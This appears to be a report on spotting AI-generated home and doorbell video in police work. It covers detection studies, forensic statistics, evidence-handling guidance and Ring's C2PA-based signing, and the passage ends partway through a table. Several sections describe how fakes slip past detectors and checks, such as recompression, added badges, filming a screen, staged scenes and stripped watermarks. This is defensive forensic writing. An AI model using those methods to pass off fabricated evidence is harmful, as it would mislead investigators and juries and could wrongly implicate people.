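Liang and colleagues also looked for generated clips that fooled everyone. All three reviewers had labeled 1,080 generated clips real, and two more people then judged those clips without knowing their origin. All five viewers were fooled by 633 clips, about half of which came from Kling and Seedance. These reviewers had unusual practice, since each judged about 2,400 generated clips on average, whereas a juror may see only one.

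*The Authentication Illusion*, by the legal scholars Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, reports a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They were at chance on images and audio and below it on video and text.

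Legal training did not help participants tell genuine media from fabricated media. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, because participants were most confident about the type of media they judged least accurately. For video, they leaned toward dismissing genuine recordings as fabricated, the mistake a lawyer using the liar's dividend wants jurors to make.

The two studies disagree about whether people can tell real video from fake better than chance. Liang's reviewers could, though they accepted fakes (33.9% of judgments) more often than they rejected real clips. They also saw different videos and had far more practice, which could explain the difference in results. Jurors have help that neither group had, such as testimony from the camera's owner and cross-examination. But a judge or detective who assesses a clip only by eye has little reason to expect to do better than the people in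 these studies.

*Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on how viewers become suspicious of a video. The researchers ran them online in 2023, with 333, 355 and 365 participants in the United States, and used one video of a presenter explaining viruses. Some participants saw the original, while others saw a version with a visual or sound fault or with a synthetic face, voice or both.

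In the third experiment, 54% of viewers of the video with a synthetic face and voice said it had been digitally altered. Among viewers of the original recording, 14% said the same and another 39% were unsure. The fully synthetic version scored 5.64 out of 7 for credibility, compared with 6.18 for the original. Many viewers were suspicious, but credibility fell only slightly, at least for an uncontroversial lesson on viruses.

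The faults in the other versions resemble ordinary problems with home footage. In the first experiment, a double image lowered credibility from 6.2 to 5.8. In the second, 41% of viewers suspected alteration when the sound lagged the picture by one second, compared with 10% for the original. Those viewers were right, since the researchers had added the faults, but the presenter and the message were genuine. A doorbell clip with smeared faces and late sound could raise the same suspicion even if nobody had altered it.

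These experiments are weaker evidence about current fakes because the researchers made the synthetic face by animating a small portrait and pasting it into the video, a much cruder method than generating a whole scene.

### How the software did

Liang and colleagues tested seven programs built to detect generated images or video. They scored each program by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip. A perfect detector scores 100%, and guessing scores 50%. The seven had scored between 67.6% and 98.6% in earlier published tests. In this test, they averaged between 43.9% and 57.3%, depending on which generator made the fakes. The two best, ForgeLens and DeCoF, averaged about 61%.

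The researchers also set each program's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine clips. At that setting, the programs caught an average of 6.7% of the fakes from downloadable models and 4.4% of those from commercial services. Flagging clips at random at the same rate would have caught 5% of the fakes.

The best of ten general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, did somewhat better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 63.4% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine clips passed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 called almost everything real, passing more than 99% of genuine clips but catching under 5% of fakes. The wording of the question could reverse a small model's answers. Qwen3.5-0.8B caught 19.7% of fakes when asked for a simple verdict and 97.8% when asked for a more structured analysis. The increase came from calling more clips fake, without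 any improvement in telling fake clips from real ones. A detective who asks a chatbot whether a clip is fake may get an answer that depends on how she words the question.

The table compares people and software on each generator. Guessing would score 50% in the last two columns.

| Generator | Fakes that reviewers recognized | Gemini's balanced accuracy | Average AUC of seven detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
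| OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 66.6% | 56.1% |
| Wan 2.2 | 67.5% | 63.4% | 50.9% |
| Wan 2.2 Lightning | 66.6% | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| LTX | 64.6% | 74.5% | 57.3% |
| Hailuo | 63.0% | 59.9% | 54.0% |
| Runway | 59.7% | 67.8% | 43.9% |
| HappyHorse | 55.9% | 62.5% | 49.1% |
| Kling | 45.1% | 60.1% | 48.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 54.3% | 47.5% |

Gemini did not reliably catch the clips that fooled people. Its balanced accuracy was 54.7% on the 633 that all five viewers had called real, down from 61.2% on a comparable mix of generators.

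The researchers also tested AI models that other teams had trained to detect generated video. One of them, Skyra, reached a balanced accuracy of about 69%, partly by relying on clip length. When the researchers had one generator produce clips of about five seconds instead of varying lengths, one version of Skyra caught 96.4% of them, up from 33.8%. When they labeled the same frames with frame numbers instead of times, Skyra's balanced accuracy dropped to about 54%. In Skyra's training data, clips ending at exactly five seconds were disproportionately of one class, which may be how it learned the shortcut. If so, the software might label a genuine clip as fake if a neighbor trimmed it to five seconds.

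The trained detectors caught fewer fakes when the generator started from real footage. They caught an average of 70.5% of clips that Wan 2.2 made from a written description alone, 42.7% when it also had the first frame of a real video, and 28.3% when it had the first and last frames. The seven older programs did not follow this pattern, but the result suggests that a fake made from a photo of someone's porch may be harder to detect. Gemini was also worse at recognizing fakes with little movement, and most of the picture in a doorbell clip never moves.

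### What sharing removes

Liang and colleagues then altered 150 genuine clips and their generated counterparts to simulate sharing on social media. They compressed each clip again, halved its width and height, reduced it to eight frames a second, and added a badge like a news channel's.

Before the clips were altered, the trained detectors caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes. Compressing the clips again reduced that to 29.9%, and all four changes together reduced it to 1.4%. The detectors labeled nearly all the clips real, so a detective who ran a shared clip through one of them could mistake its failure for a sign that the footage was genuine. The seven older programs were already close to chance, and their average AUC fell from 51.4% to 47.3%.

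Adding only the badge to compressed clips cut the share of fakes caught from 29.9% to 14.0%. The researchers did not test a camera company's logo or a time stamp, but either might have a similar effect.

### How one motion detector works

*Latent Advection Deficit* (Umar, Sahar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether movement can explain the changes between video frames. In a real video, much of the change from one frame to the next comes from things moving, so shifting each part of a frame along its path should come close to reproducing the next frame. In a generated video, textures may flicker or shapes drift in ways that movement does not explain.

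The program works in five steps:

1. It takes 16 evenly spaced frames and uses an existing neural network to turn each into a compact grid of numbers that summarizes the picture.
2. For every point in a frame, a second network estimates where that point was in the frame before. Engineers call this estimate optical flow.
3. The program uses the estimate to shift the earlier frame's grid, which gives a prediction of the later one.
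4. It squares the differences between the prediction and the actual grid and averages them, which gives the unexplained change. It does the same for the two grids without any shifting, which gives the total change.
5. It divides the unexplained change by the total change.

As a formula, the score is:

R = unexplained change ÷ (total change + 0.0001)

The small constant prevents division by zero when nothing in the picture changes. If a man walking up a path produces 100 units of total change, and 43 remain after the program shifts him along his route, the score is 0.43. That is about the average for 50 genuine clips the researchers examined. Swapping two neighboring frames in each clip raised the average to 0.71. Playing the clips backward barely changed the average, so the score measures continuity, not whether events happen in a sensible order.

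The full detector combines this score with three other measures of how the motion and picture vary. On 967 clips, 519 of them genuine, its AUC was 83.0%, compared with 79.2% for the score alone. It did little better than chance on genuine videos with manipulated faces, at 56.1%, so it might miss a real recording of a burglary into which someone had swapped a neighbor's face.

To classify clips as real or generated, the researchers set a score threshold meant to catch 90% of fakes and tested it on a subset of 385 clips. The detector flagged 29 of the 32 generated clips, but it also wrongly flagged 92 of the 353 genuine ones, a false-positive rate of 26.06%.

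The genuine clips came from DAVIS, a research collection of high-resolution natural scenes, not from doorbell cameras, and all 32 fakes came from a single generator. The detector's weaknesses suggest that it would do worse on doorbell footage. Its AUC was 70.1% in clips with little motion, compared with 89.5% in clips with a lot. In a small trial with 64 clips, its AUC fell from 80.9% at 30 frames a second to 62.9% at 15 and 59.8% at ten. A fixed doorbell camera recording at 15 frames a second combines both problems. Compression alone lowered performance only slightly, at least at the levels Umar and colleagues tried. They warn against using the scores as the only basis for accusing someone of fabricating a video.

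### What a flag is worth

Even if the detector worked as well on doorbell video as on DAVIS, the chance that a flagged clip was fake would depend on how many of the tested clips were fake. Suppose a police department ran it on 10,000 home clips, of which 100 were fake. At 90% sensitivity, it would flag 90 of the fakes. It would also flag 26.06% of the 9,900 genuine clips, or about 2,580. Only 90 of the 2,670 flagged clips, about 3.4%, would be fake.

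If one clip in five were fake, the same detector would be right about 46% of the time:

| Share of 10,000 clips that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Chance that a flagged clip is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 2,580 | 3.4% |
| 1 in 5 | 1,800 | 2,085 | 46% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 1,303 | 78% |

An expert who told jurors that the detector catches 90% of fakes would be accurate but could easily mislead them. They might think a flagged clip has a 90% chance of being fake, which isn't true in any row of the table.

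A likelihood ratio shows how much a flag should change the odds that a clip is fake. The detector flags 90% of fakes and 26.06% of genuine clips, so it is about 3.45 times as likely to flag a fake. A detective can multiply her starting odds by this ratio. If she estimates that one clip in 100 is fake, her odds of 1 to 99 become 3.45 to 99 after a flag, which is again about 3.4%. If she estimates one in five, her odds of 1 to 4 become 3.45 to 4, or about 46%.

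To go from a one in 100 chance that a clip is fake to a 95% chance, an investigator would need a likelihood ratio of nearly 1,900. Several pieces of evidence can reach that together, because she can multiply their ratios if they are independent. Two detection programs probably are not, since the same blur or compression can mislead both. The suspect's clock-in time at work and the log in the owner's Ring account are much closer to independent.

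The ratio of 3.5 is uncertain. Umar and colleagues give a plausible range of 19.8% to 32.9% for the false-positive rate, which implies a ratio between about 2.7 and 4.5, and 32 fakes are too few to estimate the sensitivity precisely. Liang's human reviewers had a ratio of about 2.6. The seven older programs, set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine clips, had a ratio of about 0.9 on fakes from commercial services, so a flag from them carried no useful information.

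In theory, a detective can learn more when the motion detector doesn't flag a clip than when it does. If one in five clips is fake, only about 3% of the unflagged clips will be fake. But the detector is so poor at separating real from fake low-frame-rate video that neither result would help her much.

An investigator can use how a clip arrived to make a starting estimate of the chance that it is AI-generated. The estimate should be lower for a recording that an owner selected through Community Requests than for one from a stranger with a grudge against the person in it. Few published figures exist to check the estimate against.

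### Traces in the file

A forensic examiner can also look for traces of how a file was made, which do not depend on how convincing the scene looks. This works best with the native file.

**Encoding structure.** An MP4 file consists of labeled blocks, some holding compressed video and others holding settings such as the timing of the frames. Programs differ in how they order the blocks, how often they store a complete picture and what identifying information they add. An examiner can compare the disputed file with a fresh clip exported from the same model of camera running the same software. If the disputed file has the structure that a phone's editing app produces, it passed through that app, but the owner may only have trimmed it. A messaging service may rewrite the blocks, leaving traces only of the last program that saved the file. A skilled forger can also copy a camera's structure.

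Tiny manufacturing flaws make the pixels in a camera's sensor respond slightly differently to light, which leaves a faint, fixed pattern of noise in everything the camera records. To find this pattern, an examiner subtracts the visible scene from many frames of footage known to come from the camera and averages what remains. If the disputed clip has the same pattern, that is strong evidence that it came from that camera. The test requires the camera or a good supply of its recordings, and Umar and colleagues note that repeated compression can alter the fine detail that such methods rely on. A mismatch therefore means little for a small, blurry clip. A matching clip could still be fake, because a forger could play a generated video on a screen in front of the real camera, and the recording would contain that camera's noise.

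The place, date and time determine the sun's position, so an examiner can calculate how a shadow should fall. On level ground, a shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. A man six feet tall casts a six-foot shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a shadow of about 10.4 feet when it is at 30. If a clip is said to show him when the sun was at 30 degrees, but his shadow is six feet long, the time or the scene is wrong.

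A fixed camera makes it easier to check shadows. Genuine clips from the days before and after show where the porch post's shadow falls at that hour, so the examiner doesn't have to calculate it. They also show which cars were parked outside and whether the plant by the door had been moved. The examiner still has to allow for the distortion of a wide lens, and at night has only the porch light to go by. A video generator has no built-in rule for getting shadows right, but it may learn to draw plausible ones, and if it starts from a photograph taken at the claimed hour, it can copy correct ones.

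### Watermarks from the generator

Some companies label the video their generators produce. A visible watermark, such as the small Veo mark on the clip of the dog and the bear, is easy to crop out or miss. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern of tiny changes spread through the picture. Developers design these patterns to survive ordinary compression, but enough editing can destroy them.

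A watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool produced the file, but it does not prove that the event never happened. If an owner asked an AI editor to brighten a dark recording, the result could carry the same watermark as an invented scene. Someone could also run a genuine clip through such an editor to discredit it.

A missing watermark doesn't show whether a video is real, because genuine video has no watermark and neither do many fakes. The forger may have used a model that doesn't add one, turned it off in an open-weight model, or damaged it by filming a screen. The examiner may also have checked for one company's watermark when the clip came from another company's generator. Liang and colleagues recommend watermarking for future detection research, but it would mainly catch careless users of the big commercial services.

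### The acquittal in New Hampshire

Proving in court that someone made a fake requires more than spotting it. Jaxen Cole, a social media personality, was the first person charged under New Hampshire's deepfake law. Before the trial, the Laconia Daily Sun reported that prosecutors accused him of posting a police officer's body-camera video with the officer's voice digitally changed to make the officer appear to say things he had not said. Cole pleaded not guilty to two felony counts. A jury acquitted him in September 2026, Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*.

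In *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, Sandle (2026) presents the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content came from AI. That may be part of the explanation, but an acquittal doesn't show which part of the case failed. Before the trial, Cole's lawyer based her defense on the claim that the video was protected satire or parody, not that it was genuine.

The New Hampshire law, as published by the state's General Court, requires a prosecutor to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knowingly created, distributed or presented a deepfake of an identifiable person, and did so for a purpose such as embarrassing, harassing, entrapping or defaming that person. A perfect detector could show that a voice was synthetic, but not who made it or why.

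The same law makes it a separate felony if a deepfake leads to someone's arrest, and the offender must also pay for the arrested person's defense. This could apply to a neighbor who sends police a generated clip of a burglary. Proving the clip false might be harder than in Cole's case, where police could compare the altered video with the body camera's original recording. A wholly generated clip has no original, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the neighbor's devices and accounts, or on evidence that the burglary never took place.

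## Forensic guidance on collecting and preserving home video

Police can get evidence from a neighbor's devices and accounts most easily in the first days after a clip arrives, while the camera company may still have its own copy. In the United States, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a group of forensic specialists, publishes consensus recommendations on collecting and examining such evidence, but departments can set their own procedures. British police have stricter rules about who may collect video. Both sets of guidance are mainly meant to guard against lost or altered recordings, but they include steps that would also expose many fakes.

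### What SWGDE recommends

SWGDE's *Best Practices for Data Acquisition from Digital Video Recorders* covers recorders kept on site, such as in a shop or basement. It refers readers to SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Acquisition, Preservation, and Analysis* (2025) for internet-connected devices such as doorbells, whose recordings are usually stored on a company's servers.

SWGDE advises investigators to ask the company to preserve data whenever it might disappear or they don't know whether it might. SWGDE's older *Best Practices for Digital & Multimedia Evidence Video Acquisition from Cloud Storage* (2018) includes a sample request. If the owner consents, the best practice is to use the company's export tool, though the result may be less complete than what the company would produce under legal process. Investigators should hash whatever they receive and check any hash or signature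 the company supplies. They should also consider whether someone has broken into the account, and compare independent records of the same event.

SWGDE's *Guidelines for Video Evidence Canvassing and Collection* (2021) covers the search for cameras. When a member of the public sends useful video, investigators should contact the camera's owner, record the camera's settings and ask about other cameras. If the sender is anonymous, investigators should try to learn the camera's make and model. SWGDE also warns that sending a clip by email or text can alter the file.

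SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* covers laboratory work. If a file came through a public portal, or the agency did not collect it directly, the examiner should first assess whether it is an original. She should compare it with a sample from the same camera, or at least the same model, and should not rely on any single test. She may conclude that the file is consistent with an original, that it is inconsistent with one, or that the tests are inconclusive. SWGDE acknowledges that these tests cannot establish whether the events in a video happened, since a camera can make an original recording of a scripted scene.

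Doorbell clips also lack the protection of a manufacturer's proprietary format, which many older security systems use. According to SWGDE, it is almost impossible to edit video in a proprietary format and save it in the same format. Ring exports ordinary .mp4 files, which any editing program can write. Someone could alter one and put it back on a phone before police copy it, so comparing it with a sample clip is especially important.

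SWGDE's current authentication guide dates from 2024 and does not mention generated video. SWGDE's list of current documents, which runs to July 2026, shows later revisions of its guides on image authentication, video analysis and video file structure, but no revision of the 2024 guide. The 2025 recorder and cloud guides don't mention generated video either. Examiners can still use the existing tests on a generated clip, but they have no agreed procedure for reporting that a clip may never have come from a camera.

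### The British procedure

*Recovery and Acquisition of Video Evidence* (Cohen and MacLennan-Brown, 2022), written for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government research agency, sets out a procedure for British police. It requires them to seal a master copy, in the native format wherever possible, and keep it for the court. Investigators work from other copies and must mark any that they have converted.

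The procedure grades collection by difficulty. At level zero, an officer receives a file from its owner after basic online training. At level one, the officer operates a working recorder, which requires training and competency checks approved by the force. Level two covers more complicated systems, and level three covers specialist methods that require laboratory accreditation. Cohen and MacLennan-Brown do not count level zero as a forensic science activity, so the regulator's requirements start at level one. A fake is most likely to enter a case at level zero, where those requirements do not apply.

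Under the procedure, police should check where files from the public came from, if possible. Cohen and MacLennan-Brown considered native-format files uploaded from a recording device unlikely to have been altered, and anonymous files in other formats less reliable. Their view is still sensible if an officer sees the file being downloaded from the owner's account, but it is less reassuring if someone merely sends an .mp4 file and calls it the original.

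The College of Policing's *CCTV*, the official practice guidance for England and Wales, tells officers to follow their own force's protocols for confirming that footage is genuine, and it does not mention AI-generated video. It requires the officer who collects the video to compare the system's clock with a reliable one and record any difference, along with the recorder's make and model, the period copied and the exhibit number. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities statutory code of practice version 2*, in force since October 2025, sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales, so officers there have less freedom than American officers to skip such steps.

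Both systems discourage officers from filming a screen when they could copy the file. Cohen and MacLennan-Brown require a senior investigator's permission to film and a native copy of the file afterward. At a doorbell owner's house, an officer can reasonably film the screen as well as copy the file, since the film also records the owner's event list.

### What Axon Evidence records

Axon Evidence, the storage system that receives video from Ring's Community Requests, also accepts files directly from witnesses. In San Francisco, officers text or email a witness an upload link and are notified when the file arrives. The link comes from Axon's Community Request tool, which is separate from Ring's service. The San Francisco Police Department's *AXON Multimedia Import Categorization and Documentation* requires officers to enter a case number and a category for each file, but has no instruction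 to note who owns the camera or whether the file is native.

The system keeps an audit trail, a log of what happens to each file. The Ohio State Highway Patrol's *Evidence Audit Trail* (2023), for example, has 27 entries for patrol car video recorded during a standoff and shooting. It begins at 12:57:58 p.m. on January 31, when the car's light bar triggered the recording. At 4:05:56 p.m., the system validated the recording's authenticity against the camera's serial number and logged a checksum, a value that serves the same purpose as a hash. It added a SHA-256 hash 54 seconds later. When an officer opened the file that night, the system logged the officer's name, the time and the computer's network address. The system had scheduled the video for deletion in January 2025 but canceled the deletion when an officer added the video to a case.

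That trail reaches back to the moment of recording because Axon's own equipment made the video. The trail for a neighbor's clip starts much later, when an officer generates the request, according to Axon (2024), or when someone uploads the file, according to an Axon product page. It can show when the clip arrived, its hash, and everyone who opened it, but not whether the neighbor recorded the clip, trimmed it, received it from someone else, or generated it with AI.

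The automatic checks on arrival don't fill that gap either. The WRPS, a police service in Waterloo, Ontario, explains that the system scans public submissions for viruses, but a virus scan gives an officer no information about the scene. Departments can also set the system to accept every submission. According to Police Magazine, people who used Axon Citizen, an earlier tool for public submissions, could give as little contact information as they liked, yet their files received the same kind of audit trail as body-camera video. A juror could easily mistake that trail for evidence of where the clip came from.

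Cohen and MacLennan-Brown distinguish integrity, which means that a file is complete and unchanged since police acquired it, from authenticity, which means that it accurately represents what someone claims it does. People often confuse the two. An officer who brightens a dark clip changes its integrity but not its authenticity. If the camera's clock is an hour wrong, the file may have perfect integrity and still mislead a jury about the time. Some of Axon's product text encourages the confusion by claiming that the digital fingerprint assigned at upload "validates the file's authenticity", when the fingerprint establishes integrity.

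### One clip, from text message to second camera

Suppose someone breaks into a garage at about 9:40 p.m. on October 13. The next morning, a neighbor across the street texts an officer an 18-second clip of a man in a gray jacket forcing the side door. He says it came from his Ring doorbell. Her log might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Fake that the step could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 a.m. | Saved the text message, the neighbor's number and the clip. Marked the clip "copy, origin unverified". | None yet, but he cannot later claim to have sent a different clip. |
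| 11:05 a.m. | Watched him find the recording in his event list and download the native file. Filmed his screen. | A generated clip with no recording behind it, an old clip with a new date, or an edited copy of a real one. |
| 11:15 a.m. | Hashed the native file and uploaded it. | A version that someone swaps in or alters after 11:15. |
| 11:20 a.m. | Asked Ring to preserve the recording and event records. Will apply for a warrant. | A doctored event list on his phone, or a file he substituted during the download. |
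| 11:30 a.m. | Photographed the camera, rang the bell and walked to the garage. The test clip's clock was three seconds fast. | A scene generated from a street photograph with the wrong viewpoint, or a real clip with a false time. |
| 11:45 a.m. | Took a signed statement. | A clip that he forwarded for someone else but presented as his own. |
| 2:00 p.m. | Found a second camera at the corner and collected video from 9:30 to 9:50 p.m. | A break-in that never happened, or a video played on a screen in front of the doorbell. |

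The copy sent by text message and the native file will almost certainly have different hashes, which is no reason to accuse the neighbor of tampering. The officer should compare the two videos moment by moment, looking for a figure or action that appears in only one.

Her test clip shows the camera's real field of view, how large a person of her height looks beside the garage, and any error in the clock. It is also the sample recording an examiner would need, as long as she exports it the same way as the disputed clip.

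Dates may also look wrong when they aren't. SWGDE warns that a file's creation date may be the date of the download, and that a company may store times in its own time zone or in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A recording made at 9:41 p.m. in New York on October 13 could have a UTC server time of 1:41 a.m. on October 14.

If she had reason to suspect the neighbor, she should have contacted Ring before visiting him. SWGDE recommends considering this order when approaching the owner might put the evidence at risk. But if Ring's TAKE encryption protects the camera, the warrant may produce little beyond account records, which would not count against the neighbor.

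The statement should cover who else can log in to the account, whether anyone trimmed the clip, and whether the neighbor knows the man in it. A liar can answer all of this convincingly, but he will have signed a specific account that police can test. If he made the clip, the statement will also help prosecutors show that he knew the clip was false.

### Why the second camera matters

The second camera is the best check on a staged scene because the neighbor doesn't control it. He could have asked a friend to put on a gray jacket and force the door, and his doorbell, event list and Ring's servers would all hold a genuine recording of it. The second camera might show the friend leaving the neighbor's house ten minutes earlier, but it could miss the friend if they came from the other direction, so the officer should also examine the door for damage.

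SWGDE recommends searching for home cameras by starting at the scene and following the most likely routes to and from it. The College of Policing considers ten minutes of video on either side of a known time enough in most cases, which keeps the amount of video manageable. It also reminds officers that indoor cameras may face a window or doorway.

Times from different cameras can be compared only after correcting for errors in each camera's clock. Suppose the man leaves the doorbell's view at 9:41:40 on its clock and appears on the corner camera at 9:38:20 on its clock. He seems to have reached the corner more than three minutes before he left the garage, but the doorbell's clock is three seconds fast and the corner camera's is four minutes slow. The corrected times are 9:41:37 and 9:42:20, a gap of 43 seconds. If the cameras' views are 200 feet apart, he covered about 4.7 feet a second,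 a normal walking speed. A forger working only from a photograph would have trouble making the times and distance fit like this.

Finding a match usually changes the officer's confidence much more than failing to find one. Suppose a corner camera would record the man 70% of the time if the break-in was real, and a similar man would happen to pass at the right moment 1% of the time if the clip was fake. A match is then 70 times as likely with a genuine clip. If she started with odds of four to one that the clip was genuine, a match raises them to 280 to one. If the camera shows nobody, the odds fall only to about 1.2 to one, because it would miss a real burglar 30% of the time. These percentages are invented, and she would have to estimate the real ones from the street.

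The match also proves less if the neighbor based his fake on a real passerby. The gray jacket at the corner would then show only that an innocent man was on the street, and the neighbor's clip would be the only evidence that he touched the door. The officer would still need the native file or evidence from the garage itself.

### What a small department can afford

An officer in a small department could not do all of this for every parcel theft. The table gives rough estimates of the staff time needed for one clip, excluding travel and waiting.

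| Step | Staff time | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the message and its details | 5 minutes | Always |
| Get the native file, by upload link if there is no visit | 10 minutes | Always |
| Hash the file | 2 minutes, or automatic on upload | Always |
| Send a preservation request | 15 minutes | When the clip may lead to an arrest |
| Check the camera's position and clock | 30 minutes | When the clip may lead to an arrest |
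| Take a statement | 20 minutes | When the clip may lead to an arrest |
| Look for a second camera | 60 minutes | When the clip may lead to an arrest |
| Obtain and review the company's records under a warrant | 3 hours | In serious cases, or when someone disputes the clip |

A department that received 200 clips a year would need about 1,070 hours, more than half of one officer's working year, to complete every step for all of them. Doing the first three steps for every clip, the next four for 30 clips and the warrant for ten would take about 150 hours. That workload is realistic, and a careful detective would do most of it anyway.

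How thoroughly an officer investigates a clip should depend on the other evidence as well as the seriousness of the crime. If a clip is the only thing connecting a person to a minor burglary, an officer should visit the camera before arresting him. She can reasonably do less if he was caught with the stolen tools.

Investigators should plan the order of their work around how long the video is stored. An owner may not know how long his system keeps video, and SWGDE advises investigators not to rely solely on what he tells them. The preservation request takes minutes, but Amazon must first approve the officer's access to its website for police, so a small department should register before it has a case. SWGDE also recommends preparing legal templates in advance, which could cut the time needed for a warrant.

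Consent is usually quicker than a warrant, but SWGDE notes that permission to search a phone does not cover data held in the cloud. In the example, the neighbor avoids this problem by downloading the file himself. Forensic software may be another option. Forensic Focus' *Forensic Acquisition Of Ring Doorbell Data In Oxygen Forensic Detective*, a product announcement, describes a tool that extracts doorbell logs and camera snapshots from Ring's apps. Few small departments would buy it for porch thefts, but a state laboratory might have it.

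The San Francisco police tell investigators to consider saving files to a physical device if a case may take several years. Officers should also connect a clip to its case promptly. The Ohio trail shows that the system would have deleted that video after two years if no one had connected it to a case.

### A perfect record of a fake

Record-keeping that begins when police receive a file cannot show whether the video was real to begin with. If the neighbor generated the video before texting it, police could hash it, seal it and log every viewing, and they would still be preserving a fake.

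Police can address this by documenting what happened to the video before they received the file. In the example, the visit lets them match the file to an event list, the test clip lets them link the picture to a real camera, and the company's records give them a copy that the neighbor has not handled. Each step brings the start of the record closer to the moment of recording. None of these steps can show whether the event itself was real, so a staged burglary could pass every check on the file. To detect staging, police need evidence from the second camera, marks on the door or an independent witness.

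Careful custody is worth the effort even when the clip is fake. A defense expert will examine the preserved native file and may find traces that are missing from the copy sent by text. If police kept only that copy, or let someone re-save the file, neither side could tell whether an oddity came from a forger or from later handling. Careful records also preserve evidence against the forger, including the phone number he used, the file he supplied and the statement he signed.

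Departments can label each clip's origin when it arrives to reduce the risk that jurors will trust the record too much. The Ohio trail includes a custom field for the patrol car's identity, so a similar field for provenance seems feasible. It could distinguish a file that the company provided, one that an officer watched the owner download, and one that arrived by text. Officers would fill it in along with the case number, and the prosecutor and the defense would both see it before they argued about the clip.

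## Ring Verify and signing on the company's servers

An evidence system can log a neighbor's clip only from the moment it arrives, but Ring's digital signature starts the record earlier, when the clip leaves the company's servers. Ring Verify, which Ring (2026) announced on January 22, lets anyone check whether a file is still exactly as Ring exported it. The company's servers add the signature after the video has left the camera, an approach called server-side signing. A Ring spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Ring Launches Video Verification Tool to Combat Fakes* that the company built the feature on C2PA, the standard for signed records of origin.

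### How a C2PA record works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of more than 300 members behind the standard, calls its signed record a manifest or Content Credential. Software usually stores it inside the media file. The explanation published by C2PA (2025) implies roughly these steps for a video:

1. The software writes assertions, which are statements about the file. Every manifest needs one that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited".
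2. It hashes the video and stores the result in a second required assertion, the "hard binding". C2PA recommends SHA-256 unless there is a compelling reason to use something else. The manifest sits inside the same file, so the hash has to skip that part.
3. It combines the assertions into a claim, which includes a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with the company's secret key.
5. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that the matching public key belongs to the company. It can also add a time stamp from an independent service.

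If a forger changes one frame, the video's hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If he replaces that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if he updates the claim to match, the signature fails. He can replace the manifest with one signed with his own key, but then the certificate will not name the camera company.

A checking program repeats these comparisons and then traces the certificate back to an authority on its trusted list. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that they have reached a bank's real site.

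A generated video can also carry a valid credential. When an AI model makes a clip, the clip's manifest should label the source as a trained algorithm. Epstein, writing for the forensic software company Magnet Forensics in *C2PA and media authentication*, notes that AI generation tools are now the most common users of these credentials. A detective who finds one therefore has to check who signed it and what it states.

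### What Ring signs, and where

Ring adds the seal to every video that leaves its cloud, whether the owner downloads or shares it. The owner has nothing to set up, and the seal works for every camera model. This suggests that Ring signs the videos on its servers, because some older Ring cameras cannot encrypt their own video.

A video's eligibility for a Ring Verify seal depends on when it was downloaded. Help Net Security's *Ring now lets users verify whether videos have been altered* describes the feature as covering videos recorded from December 2025 onward, but Ring's own page refers to videos downloaded from then on. A clip recorded in summer 2025 and still in the owner's account in December could therefore receive a seal. Ring stores video for at most 180 days, so the only videos now too old for a seal are copies that people saved before the feature began.

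Ring's pages do not indicate that its cameras sign video. Ring's August 2026 white paper on encryption does not mention Ring Verify, but it describes newer cameras that encrypt each frame and attach an authentication tag, which reveals tampering. The tag cannot replace a signature, because anyone who holds the encryption key can make a valid tag. The owner's phone holds that key, and under TAKE Ring's servers also hold it for the first day, so an outsider could not tell which of them had made a frame. The tag also protects only the encrypted frame, so it cannot help verify the ordinary .mp4 file that an owner exports.

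To check a clip, an officer opens Ring's verification page and selects the file. According to GearBrain, a consumer technology site, the check runs in the browser without an account or special software, and the video never goes to Ring. Police can therefore test a working copy without sending evidence to Amazon. The page returns either "verified" or "not verified".

### What "verified" means

Ring defines a "verified" video as one that nobody has changed in any way since it was downloaded from Ring. Because only Ring should hold the signing key, the result is also strong evidence that the file came from Ring's servers. A forger who generates a burglary video on his laptop cannot get that result.

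Someone could get Ring's seal on a misleading video by staging a burglary on his own porch, or by playing a generated video on a large screen in front of his doorbell. In both cases, Ring's servers would receive a recording from a real camera and seal it. Some still cameras check for the second trick. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, for example, tests whether the subject is three-dimensional, but Ring's announcement describes no similar test. C2PA is meant to show whether a record is intact and its signer trusted, not whether the record is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) likewise notes that a signature ties a statement to a key without making the statement accurate.

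A seal is also poor evidence of when something happened. Suppose a neighbor reports a break-in on October 13 and downloads a clip on October 14. Ring Verify would label the clip "verified" even if the camera had recorded it on October 6. A trusted time stamp, if Ring includes one, would show only that the file existed by October 14, so the recording could be older. The officer would still need the event log to find the recording date.

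A valid seal can also expire. C2PA warns that a manifest without a trusted time stamp becomes invalid once the signing certificate expires. Ring's announcement does not mention time stamps, so a clip that passes in 2026 might fail by the time of a trial in 2029. An officer can protect against this by running the check the day she receives the file and recording the result with the file's hash.

### Why genuine clips fail

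Ring lists several ordinary reasons for a "not verified" result. The table adds what a detective can ask for in each case.

| What happened | Why the check fails | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The owner trimmed a second | The file's hash changes | A fresh download |
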